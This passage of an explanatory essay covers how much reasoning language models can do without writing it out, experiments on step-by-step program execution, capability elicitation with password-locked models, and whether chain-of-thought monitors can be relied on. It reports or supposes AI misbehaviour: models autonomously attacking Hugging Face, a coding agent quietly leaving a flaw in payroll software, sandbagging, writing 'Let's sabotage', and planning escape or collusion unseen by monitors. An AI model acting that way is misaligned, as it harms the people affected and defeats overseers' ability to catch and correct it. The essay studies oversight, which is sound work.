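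Most of these 11,662 steps are single additions inside long sums, and multiplying by one large matrix takes more than a dozen of them, so the count is not a number of reasoning steps.

The figure is also only an upper bound. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure one they know how to build, and a better circuit could be much shallower. For Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model in the same family, their automatic calculator gives 5,728 and their hand calculation gives 4,490. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) lowers the bound to 1,954 with slightly more powerful gates and a more careful arrangement. The trained model also may not use all the depth that its design allows.

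This makes it risky to compare models by their bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as evidence that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But their mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers while Gemma has 48, and they calculated its bound for a text of only 512 tokens.

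### Designs that let a model think for longer

The measure is more informative about large changes in design. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of values in each token's activations, $T$ the length of the text, and $K$ the number of reasoning steps between the input and the answer. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
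| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | $KL(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Persistent opaque memory | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a recurrent network, a chain of steps can go up through the layers or, through the stored state, across the text, so its length grows linearly with the number of tokens, $T$. Lengthening a text from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the part of the formula that depends on $T$ by a thousand. For Gemma 3 27B, the same change adds about 200 steps.

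Some recurrent designs are shallower than they look. Mamba, a popular one, usually runs one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues note that a parallel method gives the same results with only moderately more depth than a transformer. Running Mamba one token at a time doesn't make it deeper, because depth depends on what the network computes.

A model with a continuous latent chain of thought reasons without writing tokens. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the last layer's activations directly back into the first layer in place of the next token. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth of the computation by a thousand, to nearly 12 million for a model like Gemma 3 27B.

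A model with persistent opaque memory saves activations and reads them again in later conversations. Each conversation can build on what earlier ones stored, so the chain of computation that is never written as readable text can keep growing for as long as people use the model. If the memory consists of readable notes, this chain doesn't get longer.

A looped transformer runs its input through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, with about half as many parameters to store. Two loops might add no more depth than a few years of ordinary growth in model size, but a developer could choose many more. OpenAI hasn't confirmed reports that its GPT-6 Astra is looped. In one variant of the looped transformer, the early layers can also read what the deep layers stored for previous tokens, so depth grows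 in proportion to the length of the text, as in a recurrent network.

Text diffusion models work on many tokens at once. DiffusionGemma, which Google adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, and the model can replace any token it chose earlier. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. That list is an average of the codes of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

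The depth of a model like DiffusionGemma depends on whether people can read what passes between rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that if people can't read it, the upper bound on depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for the Gemma 4 model. If they can, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure is for all 48 rounds, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16.

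To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues cut the lists down to the eight most probable tokens at each position, or to only those with a probability above 3 per cent. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above 3 per cent were the final token for that position, a similar token, or one that ended up nearby. This is fairly good evidence that the lists mainly contain guesses about the text.

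Even so, a readable snapshot doesn't show how the model got from one round to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its answer, but not why. An ordinary chain of thought often includes the reasons, and opaque serial depth doesn't capture this difference.

### Deciding what counts as readable

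The DiffusionGemma calculation depends on whether the model's intermediate text is judged readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone who sees only that text can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or looking at what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is probably readable. Heavy reinforcement learning for correct answers makes this less certain, and there is no agreed point at which the text should stop counting as readable.

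Sheffield and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training begins. They count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model started from pre-training that taught it to produce material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Nearly all its possible outputs got their meaning from that pre-training. New tokens with no meaning in human language don't qualify, and neither do blends of several tokens.
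3. Nobody has directly modified the model to treat its outputs as a different kind of data.

The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer trains a translator to turn activations into paragraphs of text and back without losing information, then puts it between the steps of a latent-reasoning model. The paragraphs might look like English while acting as a code for the activations. Training also can't send corrections back through the outputs as if they were adjustable numbers, since this could turn the outputs into a private code.

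This rule gives clear answers where Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave room for argument, but it does so by ignoring the effects of ordinary post-training. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the text still counts as readable and the measured depth stays the same. The rule can therefore show that a new design allows more hidden reasoning, but not that an existing model's reasoning has become harder to follow. It also classes DiffusionGemma as very deep because of the lists of numbers, although Engels and colleagues present evidence that people can interpret most of what those lists contain.

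Another problem is that depth counts trivial steps as well as important ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs a routine twice in each of its 61 layers to repeatedly rescale a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But the routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing significant reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure and suggest making exceptions for such cases or giving more weight to steps that involve more computation.

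An error of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two ordinary transformers. It matters less for detecting a switch to latent reasoning, which could multiply the depth by a thousand. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's measure, and Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of standard designs to grow by only about 22 per cent a year.

Both measures also leave out width. A shallow model can do a lot of hidden work in parallel, and experiments are needed to find out how hard a problem it can solve without writing. Width matters even more when models work together. A thousand latent-reasoning models exchanging activations instead of text could do about a thousand times as much hidden computation as one of them, though the longest chain of steps might be no longer. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second figure, the total computation that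 a group of models can do without communicating in readable text.

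## How reliably models execute programs, and what a failed test shows

The proofs about written computation assume that the model never makes a mistake. Real models do, so researchers have measured how many steps of a program a model can carry out in writing before it makes one.

### Random Turing machines

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, generated 116 random Turing machines with two, four or eight states and starting tapes of 8 to 64 symbols. Each machine halts after exactly 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions (single machine steps). The prompt contains the machine's rules, its tape and a seven-step recipe for one transition. The model has to find the current state and the symbol next to it, look up the matching rule, and replace a short piece of the tape. It explains each step and prints the new tape, which a Python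 program compares with the correct one. If the tapes match, the program prompts the model for the next transition; otherwise, it ends the run.

The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. They ran each machine twice, once with the whole conversation in the context window and once with only the instructions and the current tape. Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 transitions for all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full conversation did best, but its accuracy was below 25 per cent from 60 transitions on. Only Gemini and GPT-5.2 ever completed all 128 transitions, and only with the full conversation.

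Because a run ends at the first mistake, the 25 per cent figure is the share of runs in which Gemini made no mistakes up to transition 60. Lima and colleagues describe it as the chance of a correct transition, which makes Gemini sound much worse than it is. For a quarter of the runs to get that far, Gemini must have got about 97.7 per cent of single transitions right.

This is a very expensive way to run a program. The average run cost 4 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.71 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these runs, the program had to resend the full conversation for every transition. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because its runs ended sooner. Even if every Gemini run had lasted 128 transitions, each transition would have cost more than a cent, or over $13,000 for a million. A simple simulator on a laptop can run a million transitions in about a second without a mistake.

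When the paper came out in November 2026, Google and OpenAI had both released much stronger models than the ones it tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, dates from June 2025. Lima and colleagues also left most settings at their defaults. With the full conversation, the two GPT models wrote about 6,000 tokens per run and Gemini wrote 37,000. Gemini's runs lasted longer, which explains some of the gap, but the GPT models may also have done less reasoning than they were capable of.

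### Tag systems

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used tag systems, which are closely related to the Lag systems in the universality proofs. A 2-tag system reads the first symbol of a string, appends the symbols given by the rule for it, and deletes the first two. With the rules B → D, E → D and C → EEEDD, the string BAEEC becomes EECD, then CDD, then DEEEDD.

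Their benchmark, TMBench, consists of 100 random 2-tag systems, each with five symbols. The model has to write out the string after every step, for 30 steps or until the system halts, and it passes if it makes no mistakes. The table compares some of the results with scores on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students:

| Model | Tag systems passed | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
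| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 92.0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 86% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 48.1% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the pass rate and the average score on three reasoning benchmarks, and conclude that executing simple rules is a basic ability behind harder reasoning. But they calculated the correlation from 12 selected models, which didn't include o3-mini or DeepSeek-V3, two models that fit the pattern badly.

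It is also strange that DeepSeek-R1 did so much worse than DeepSeek-V3, since R1 is the version trained to reason at length. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may explain this, because a model could use up much of it on reasoning before it finished writing out the strings. If so, the low scores of R1 and o3-mini reflect the token limit more than their ability to follow rules.

Gemini did equally well when the researchers replaced the letters with numerals, Greek letters or punctuation marks, so it probably wasn't relying on familiar strings. It did worse when each step deleted more than about ten symbols, and its score approached zero beyond 15. Wu and colleagues also ran Gemini on ten systems for up to 1,000 steps. Its first mistake came as early as step 16 and as late as step 683.

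### Why long runs go wrong

The risk of a mistake adds up over a run, so a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the error rate also rises during a run. Their task is a simple loop. The model has a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It doesn't have to plan or know anything that isn't in the prompt. When Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models they tested first, had to answer without written reasoning, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but more than half its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns.

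To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation to make a chosen proportion of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate in long conversations when the earlier answers were correct, but mistakes still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because training teaches models to produce likely continuations, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

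Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. For models without written reasoning, removing the earlier turns from the context window helped. In the Turing machine experiment, by contrast, models did better with the whole conversation in context. This may be because a run ended at the first mistake, so the conversation contained only correct transitions, which could serve as worked examples.

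Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once, asked for the total in a single reply, and measured the most words each model could handle with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Models that had to answer directly managed no more than about six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Gemini scored lowest of these four but had come first on both the Turing machines and the tag systems, so a model's rank on one kind of program is a poor guide to its rank on another. These numbers don't measure how well models follow chains of dependent steps, because a model can add up a long list in parallel.

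### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a paper from Apple started a public argument about what such failures mean. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
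- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On every puzzle, the models did well at small sizes, then collapsed and found almost no correct solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Beyond that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle, the models still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that there may be fundamental barriers to general reasoning in models of this kind.

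*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment was at fault, partly because the models ran out of tokens. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that is roughly five times the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. However, a solution for 12 disks fits, and the collapse came well before that. Lawsen accepts this but suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. Some outputs do break off with a remark that the pattern continues.

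This may explain some failures, but it can't explain most of them. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so. Stopping early to save space would leave moves out, but it wouldn't produce illegal ones. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with seven disks. The model was correct up to move 22, then tried to put disk 5 onto the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, about halfway through a proper solution, and ended with a statement that all the disks had arrived.

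Lawsen's second objection was right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing puzzles that can't be solved. They removed these cases from a later version of the paper. They also pointed out that the models they tested had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 moves.

The third objection was that listing moves is the wrong test. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This replaces written computation with external execution, because the computer that runs the program makes the moves. A correct program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but not that it can follow it for 32,767 steps. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools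 for this reason, and compare using them to a student asking for software in an exam on integration. A deployer has less reason to exclude them, because trouble with listing moves by hand hardly limits what a chatbot can compute if it can run code.

The finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help is also weaker than it looks. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is recursive, meaning it solves the puzzle by first solving smaller copies of it. To follow it, a model has to keep track of which smaller puzzle it is solving, as well as where the disks are.

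Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks and often got stuck in loops of legal moves.

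The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for the three-pair puzzle that their models failed to solve. The number of moves therefore explains very little of the puzzle's difficulty, and the early failures were specific to particular models.

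The results for the Tower of Hanoi have held up better. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same sharp collapse in tests of models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning. Each move was a separate task. The model received a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the surrounding program passed to the next call.

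Keeping each step separate prevents earlier mistakes and irrelevant text from building up in the context window. But the model still made a mistake about once in a thousand steps, so a single chain of calls would have had practically no chance of completing a million steps. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same separation of steps as a baseline in its tests on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

Meyerson and colleagues therefore put every step to a vote. The program kept asking for answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of $k$ with probability

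$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the wrong answer wins at about one step in a billion, so a run of a million steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of no mistakes. The required lead $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer runs would need only slightly more votes per step.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they weren't entirely. The model made mistakes far more often at a few positions than at the rest, for no obvious reason, and one position needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such errors, the program discarded any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were less reliable, and about 10 per cent of those over 700 tokens were wrong.

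Wu and colleagues had argued that a model generating text token by token must eventually fail as the number of steps grows. That is true of a model working alone with a fixed error rate, but a surrounding program can lower the error rate without access to the right answers. The program in this experiment only counted votes and checked the format of the answers, without checking them against the rules of the puzzle.

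Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped when they held the vote on the final total. After many steps, most of the totals may be wrong, so the right one can easily lose. On a single step, the right answer is nearly always the most common.

The small model solved the million-step problem only after the researchers had divided it into identical steps and given the model the strategy. The run took more than three million calls to solve a puzzle that a short program can solve in about a second. In early experiments, models that divided up the work themselves had promising results on multiplying long numbers, but many real tasks don't break down into steps that a model usually gets right.

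### What a failure proves

The million-step run showed that an existing model could carry out a long procedure without any change to its parameters. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier collapse at eight disks that language models can't do this would have been wrong about that model. The change was in the *elicitation*, which is the prompts, tools or training that a tester uses to bring out an ability.

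Passing a test shows that the ability exists, at least in the combination of model and surrounding program that the tester used, but failing shows only that the test didn't elicit it. Van Duijn and colleagues set out three possible explanations for a similar problem, in which models can answer questions about what other people believe but don't act accordingly. The ability may be missing. The model may have it but not use it unless the prompt makes clear that it is needed. Or the model may represent the relevant facts internally without using them to choose its actions. Asking about people's beliefs before asking for an action improves the results, which favours the second explanation in those cases.

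Prompting has limits, and training can bring out much more. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate the way a Turing machine works. They wrote Python programs for 18 tasks and had each program print a record of what it was doing. The records break the work into the smallest possible steps, leave none of them out, and copy out the values needed at the start of each one. The researchers trained the model on 100,000 short examples per task and then tested it on longer ones. The table shows its scores on the longest inputs for four types of algorithm:

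| Type of algorithm | Before training | After training | After training on records with larger steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursion | 3.0% | 87.0% | 32.0% |
| Backtracking | 4.0% | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Greedy choice | 3.4% | 62.0% | 16.0% |
| Simulation | 38.6% | 90.0% | 73.6% |

A tester who tried only the original model would have concluded that it could hardly do recursion, while one who trained it on coarser records would have found a modest ability. The training format also mattered for adding large numbers. On the longest sums, the trained model scored 86.5 per cent, while models trained with two earlier formats scored 24 and 35 per cent. Hua and colleagues found that plain records worked as well as ones written in the conversational style of human reasoning.

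However, these results don't show that the ability was latent in the original model. With 100,000 examples, the training may have taught the model a skill it didn't have. The less training a model needs, the more plausible it is that the ability was already there. For a deployer, this distinction matters only if users can't train the model themselves. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to bring out a latent ability or to teach it a new one.

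Researchers can judge an elicitation method more easily on a model that is known to have the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered all of it, and sometimes also unlocked other abilities hidden behind different passwords. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less dependably.

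This is encouraging for evaluators who can fine-tune, but the hidden abilities in these experiments may have been unusually easy to recover. The researchers had added the lock in a short round of training, and a little more training could undo it. An ability that a model has never shown under any prompt may be harder to bring out. The method also works least well on tasks that no human can demonstrate, which is where evaluators need it most.

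### What an evaluator should report

A report of a failed test should include the test conditions, because "The model can't do this" is too vague to be useful to a deployer. For example, a tester could write, "The model had a Python interpreter and 100,000 tokens per attempt. We tried 12 prompts, then fine-tuned it on 500 solved examples, and it failed all 300 attempts that followed." Another tester can repeat this test, and a deployer can compare the conditions with those real users will have.

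Test conditions should be at least as generous as those in deployment. If a chatbot will have a code interpreter, a test without one underestimates what it can do. If the company offers no fine-tuning, an evaluator can reasonably rely more on prompting, but a company that plans to publish the model's parameters has to assume that other people will train it. The evaluator should also count answers that hit the token limit separately from wrong answers.

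It also helps to record what kind of mistake the model made. *LEAD* has the model give both a move and the resulting position in its puzzles, which makes it possible to tell a bad move from a good move whose resulting position was worked out wrongly. A deployer could fix the second kind of mistake by having ordinary software keep track of the position.

The number of attempts limits what a failure can rule out. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time under those conditions. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 samples for each puzzle size, and at the same confidence level, 25 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 11 per cent. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran ten trials, which raises that limit to 26 per cent. Even a 1 per cent success rate can be too high if users can tell when an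 attempt has worked, because 100 attempts would give them a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

That limit applies only to the conditions tested, and no calculation can extend it to every prompt and every kind of training. To estimate how much the main test missed, the evaluator can lock a similar ability behind a password in a copy of the model and ask a separate team, who don't know the password, to recover it with the same methods and budget. If the team recovers only half of the locked model's original performance, the evaluator has good reason to think that the main test also missed a lot. If the team recovers all of it, the main test's failure to find the ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it, although a natural ability may still be harder to find than a locked one.

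Such a report also goes out of date. The longest Tower of Hanoi solution that gpt-4.1-mini could complete grew enormously without any change to its parameters, because someone wrote a better program to run it. A deployer who adds a tool, raises a token limit or connects a model to a new harness should therefore repeat any test whose result depended on the old set-up.

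## Whether overseers can rely on reading a model's written reasoning

Testing before release can show a model's abilities, but overseers of a deployed model also want to know what it is about to do. Developers often look for this in the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious so the developer can block an action or ask a person to check it.

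Reading a model's written reasoning helps overseers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

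It is harder to say what an overseer should conclude when the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

### The argument and a gap in it

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the best-known case for monitoring. The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main argument has three premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a model would need a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.
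2. A transformer can't complete a long chain like this internally, so it has to write some of it down.
3. People, or other models, can understand what it writes.

The second premise comes from the limit on sequential steps in a forward pass, which forces a model to use its text as working memory. The third relies on pre-training, which gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

Korbak and colleagues explain why a model's reasoning might be more revealing than its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result does not directly reward reasoning that looks innocent. Models have written things like "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before misbehaving.

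A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues call this *propensity*, as opposed to *necessity*, and regard it as much less dependable. Propensity helps a monitor catch some misbehaviour, but a model that could have reasoned silently may have done so. Written reasoning that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the monitors' success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

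Even if all three premises are true, the incriminating part of the reasoning may not appear in the text. Suppose a coding agent repairs a company's payroll software and deliberately leaves a flaw in it. The agent may need pages of reasoning to understand the software, but an honest agent would write the same pages. The decision to leave the flaw could take so little reasoning that the agent doesn't need to write it down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. To rule it out, the first premise has to apply to the harmful part of the plan, not just to the task as a whole.

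### Whether serious harm takes long reasoning

When Korbak and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought models probably could not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack or copy their own parameters to another computer without anyone noticing. They expected that models capable of this would depend on elaborate planning. The Hugging Face attack somewhat supports that view, since the models' written reasoning helped people reconstruct the attack.

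But some harmful acts don't need a plan. An agent that can approve payments, for example, can do a lot of damage by approving the wrong one. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff suggest that the equivalent of three minutes of human thought might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They think it is probably too little for a model to plan a long-term bid for power or decide to collude with other copies of itself.

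The researcher Rohan Subramani makes a similar guess in terms of "hops", steps that each use the answer to the one before. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes between zero and three hops and that escaping human control takes a great many, but nobody has measured either number.

The first premise is therefore plausible for elaborate schemes and doubtful for single bad decisions. A deployer can make it more plausible by limiting the harm one decision can do. An agent that needs approval to send money or delete records has to get past that check to cause the same harm, which usually takes more planning.

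### Timing thought that leaves no trace

To test the second premise, researchers have to measure how much models can work out without writing out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, using 43 benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. They used prompts and limits on output format to prevent the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

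The result for each model is a *no-CoT time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that the model gets right half the time under these conditions. Calculating it requires knowing how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI. Some benchmarks came with human times. For others, the researchers timed people in small trials, and for the rest they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the times after showing it examples of real ones.

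They then fit a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a question, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of three minutes and $\beta$ is 1. It would get 75 per cent of one-minute questions right, 25 per cent of nine-minute questions and 10 per cent of 27-minute questions. A horizon is therefore not a ceiling, and an overseer who worries about rare successes should look at the lower part of the curve as well as the middle.

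GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. Ward and colleagues found that the horizon has doubled every 373 days. If that trend continues, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, equivalent to the horizon growing by a factor of 4.5 to 1.4 each year.

Using a model to estimate human times is a weakness, but the horizon still doubled roughly every year when the researchers used only questions with measured human times. They also tried a measure that doesn't use human times. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, or roughly two pages of text, and horizons have doubled every 437 days.

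For comparison, earlier research on software tasks found that the horizon of models allowed to reason in writing doubled every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. This is good for monitoring, since an overseer can read that reasoning.

A time horizon in minutes doesn't measure how many dependent steps a model can take. A person might spend three minutes multiplying numbers, which a network can largely do in parallel, or trying to remember a fact that the network recalls immediately. Ward and colleagues included many questions that need reasoning, but some test only recall. They regard their figures as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, partly because a reasoning model may do unusually badly when forced to answer right away.

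### Extra room to think

Meaningless filler text before the answer can raise these scores. In earlier experiments, models benefited from filler, such as rows of dots, only after special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that newer models can benefit without that training.

Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests, and told them to reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent right. It got 51 per cent right when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Standard dummy text and five copies of the problem each worked as well as counting. The improvement was larger on long arithmetic expressions, where ten copies of the problem raised the score from 47 to 60 per cent.

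Filler didn't help every model. GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from it, and Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53 to 32 per cent, although repeating the problem raised it to 68. Very long filler often made results worse.

Filler helps only with work that can be done in parallel. It can help with arithmetic because a network can compute different parts of an expression at the same time. Greenblatt says the results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, even on word problems, where models may make mistakes in the calculations.

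Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens a model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, which is about five months of progress at the rate Ward and colleagues measured. This gain is small for an overseer, but a developer who measures the horizon without filler or repeats will slightly underestimate it. The gain also means that overseers can't assume a model was doing nothing else while it read or wrote a long passage of harmless text.

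### Planning without writing

The second premise is about chains of dependent steps, which a different kind of test measures more directly. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead from a hub. With two paths of three steps, the map might be H–A–B–C and H–D–E–F, where H is the hub. The model receives the links and a destination, say F, and has to name the first stop on the way there. A and D look alike from the hub, so the model has to connect F to E, and E to D, before it can answer, and longer paths require more of these steps.

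The researchers trained each model on puzzles of only one length and graded only the final answer. A tiny transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve puzzles with three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are at least thousands of times larger, reached five steps after fine-tuning. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven when the prompt contained solved examples. A model counts as reaching a given length if it does detectably better than guessing, which is a lenient test.

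Larger models did much better on puzzles with many paths, but only slightly better on long ones. When the researchers taught models to write out the route backwards from the destination, they solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates.

The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could then solve some puzzles with up to eight steps. Training that rewards only complete solutions doesn't reinforce partial progress, so a network may never find a method it is capable of using.

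*The Depth Ceiling* presents this as support for monitoring, because scale alone did little to deepen silent planning. That conclusion is fair for models trained only on the hardest version of a problem. But the paper also cites earlier work in which small transformers, trained on easy and hard puzzles together, learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass. Ordinary training data contains problems of every difficulty, so it may be closer to that mixture than to a set of only eight-step puzzles. GPT-5.4's result is more informative about ordinary training, since the model had been through its developer's full training and still managed only seven steps.

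### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers more than once. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry." Kahn also quotes Wildeford, who called the design "potentially reckless". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes Greenblatt as saying it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

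A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, and several of the critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that competitors would copy the method with many more loops, until overseers could learn very little from the written reasoning.

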